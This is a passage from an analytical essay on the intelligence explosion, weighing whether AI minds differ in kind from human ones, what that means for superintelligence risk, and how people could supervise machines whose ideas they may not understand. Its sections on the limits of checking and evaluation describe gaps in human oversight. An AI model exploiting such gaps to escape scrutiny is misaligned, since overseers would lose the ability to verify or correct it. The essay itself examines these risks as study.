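Whether AI can supply so much effort is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI's capability, the share of AI research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the research it produces per unit of computing on those tasks. The paper estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are high enough for a self-sustaining loop, but the intervals are wide. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

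Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would quickly make AI far better, but questions whether a shortage of very capable workers is the main obstacle to new technology in general. That doubt applies less to the search for new algorithms than to, say, the search for new medicines, because finding algorithms takes mostly thinking and computing.

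More searching helps only if it reaches new places. Genewein and colleagues discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner that systems trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form fundamentally new ones. They think it highly improbable that a model trained only on the science known before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If half of the probability in u belongs to regions that no system descended from human ideas would reach, a tenfold acceleration gives a 22% chance of a find instead of 45%. If nothing turns up, u falls to 0.36 instead of 0.10, because a failed search is good evidence only about the places that such systems can reach.

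### When a difference of degree is enough

DragonGod, who holds the mapped view, also expects superintelligent machines to be much less powerful than others fear, partly because many useful problems may require search times that grow exponentially. Several of DragonGod's readers on LessWrong replied that the distinction between degree and kind hardly matters for risk, because a machine that could destroy humanity would be just as dangerous whether it was a new kind of mind or a much faster and better-informed one. One reader gave the example of a medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder. Both have the same kind of brain, but the lord doesn't understand what is happening.

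I think these readers are right. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to a superintelligence, even if none was cleverer than a person. Suppose there were a hundred thousand AI systems that could do research as well as human experts. If their number grew fivefold a year, as research effort does in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, they would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers within three years.

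A better mind can also outperform a very large number of others without being a new kind of mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people. Four world-class players suggested the team's moves, and the crowd analysed the options and voted.

AI could still be dangerous even if every possible mind works by known forms of algorithmic problem solving. Exponential search times limit how much extra computing helps, but they limit people too, and a machine can outdo its opponents without finding perfect solutions.

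### Understanding and checking

Whether machines differ from people in kind matters more for how well people could supervise them. A person given a machine's answer might understand why it is right, or only be able to check that it is. On the mapped view, people could in principle always understand, but might not have time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The remedy would be to slow the machines down or have them spend more effort on explanations.

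The unexplored-space view allows, but doesn't require, that some of a machine's ideas are closed to human minds. If some were, extra time would not help people understand them, and people would have to rely on checking. A computer can check a proof, but people can test an economic policy only by trying it and waiting. A good record is also limited evidence when nobody knows the reason for it. To be 95% confident that a machine's plans go badly wrong less than once in 10,000 times, people would have to see about 30,000 succeed in a row, and even that would cover only plans like the ones they had seen.

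Developers have a similar difficulty, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. They need to score a system to improve it, and nobody has a method for scoring general intelligence that works well above the human level. Without one, progress might stall or the systems might get worse. If machines find new kinds of method, they will therefore probably find them first in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers. Such a discovery might not improve AI's judgement about politics or war as quickly.

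### Observations that would favour each view

Fast progress alone favours neither view, because both predict it if computing keeps growing. These observations would favour the mapped view:

- Forecasts based only on computing and data, published in advance, stay accurate as effective compute grows another millionfold.
- Studies of software progress keep tracing it to better data and wider use of known methods.
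- AI systems built on different principles keep arriving at the same methods, as the small networks that add on a clock seem to have done.
- Mathematicians learn the method behind the Riemann proof within a few years and use it on other problems without AI.

These would favour the unexplored-space view:

- A system becomes much better at many unrelated tasks without more computing or data, and its advantage grows as the tasks get harder.
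- Machines repeatedly beat limits that experts had inferred from known methods, on problems small enough to matter in practice.
- As AI systems get stronger, judges can place fewer and fewer of their solutions in families of methods that people listed beforehand.
- People use a machine's method for decades, but nobody learns to apply it without the machine.

Some experiments would give evidence about f but almost none about u. If researchers could train a large model only on ideas from before Newton, they could see whether it arrived at universal gravitation. Success would show that a machine can form important concepts missing from its training data, which would raise the probability that machines would find an unknown region if there is one. It would hardly change the probability that such a region exists, because people have already discovered gravitation.
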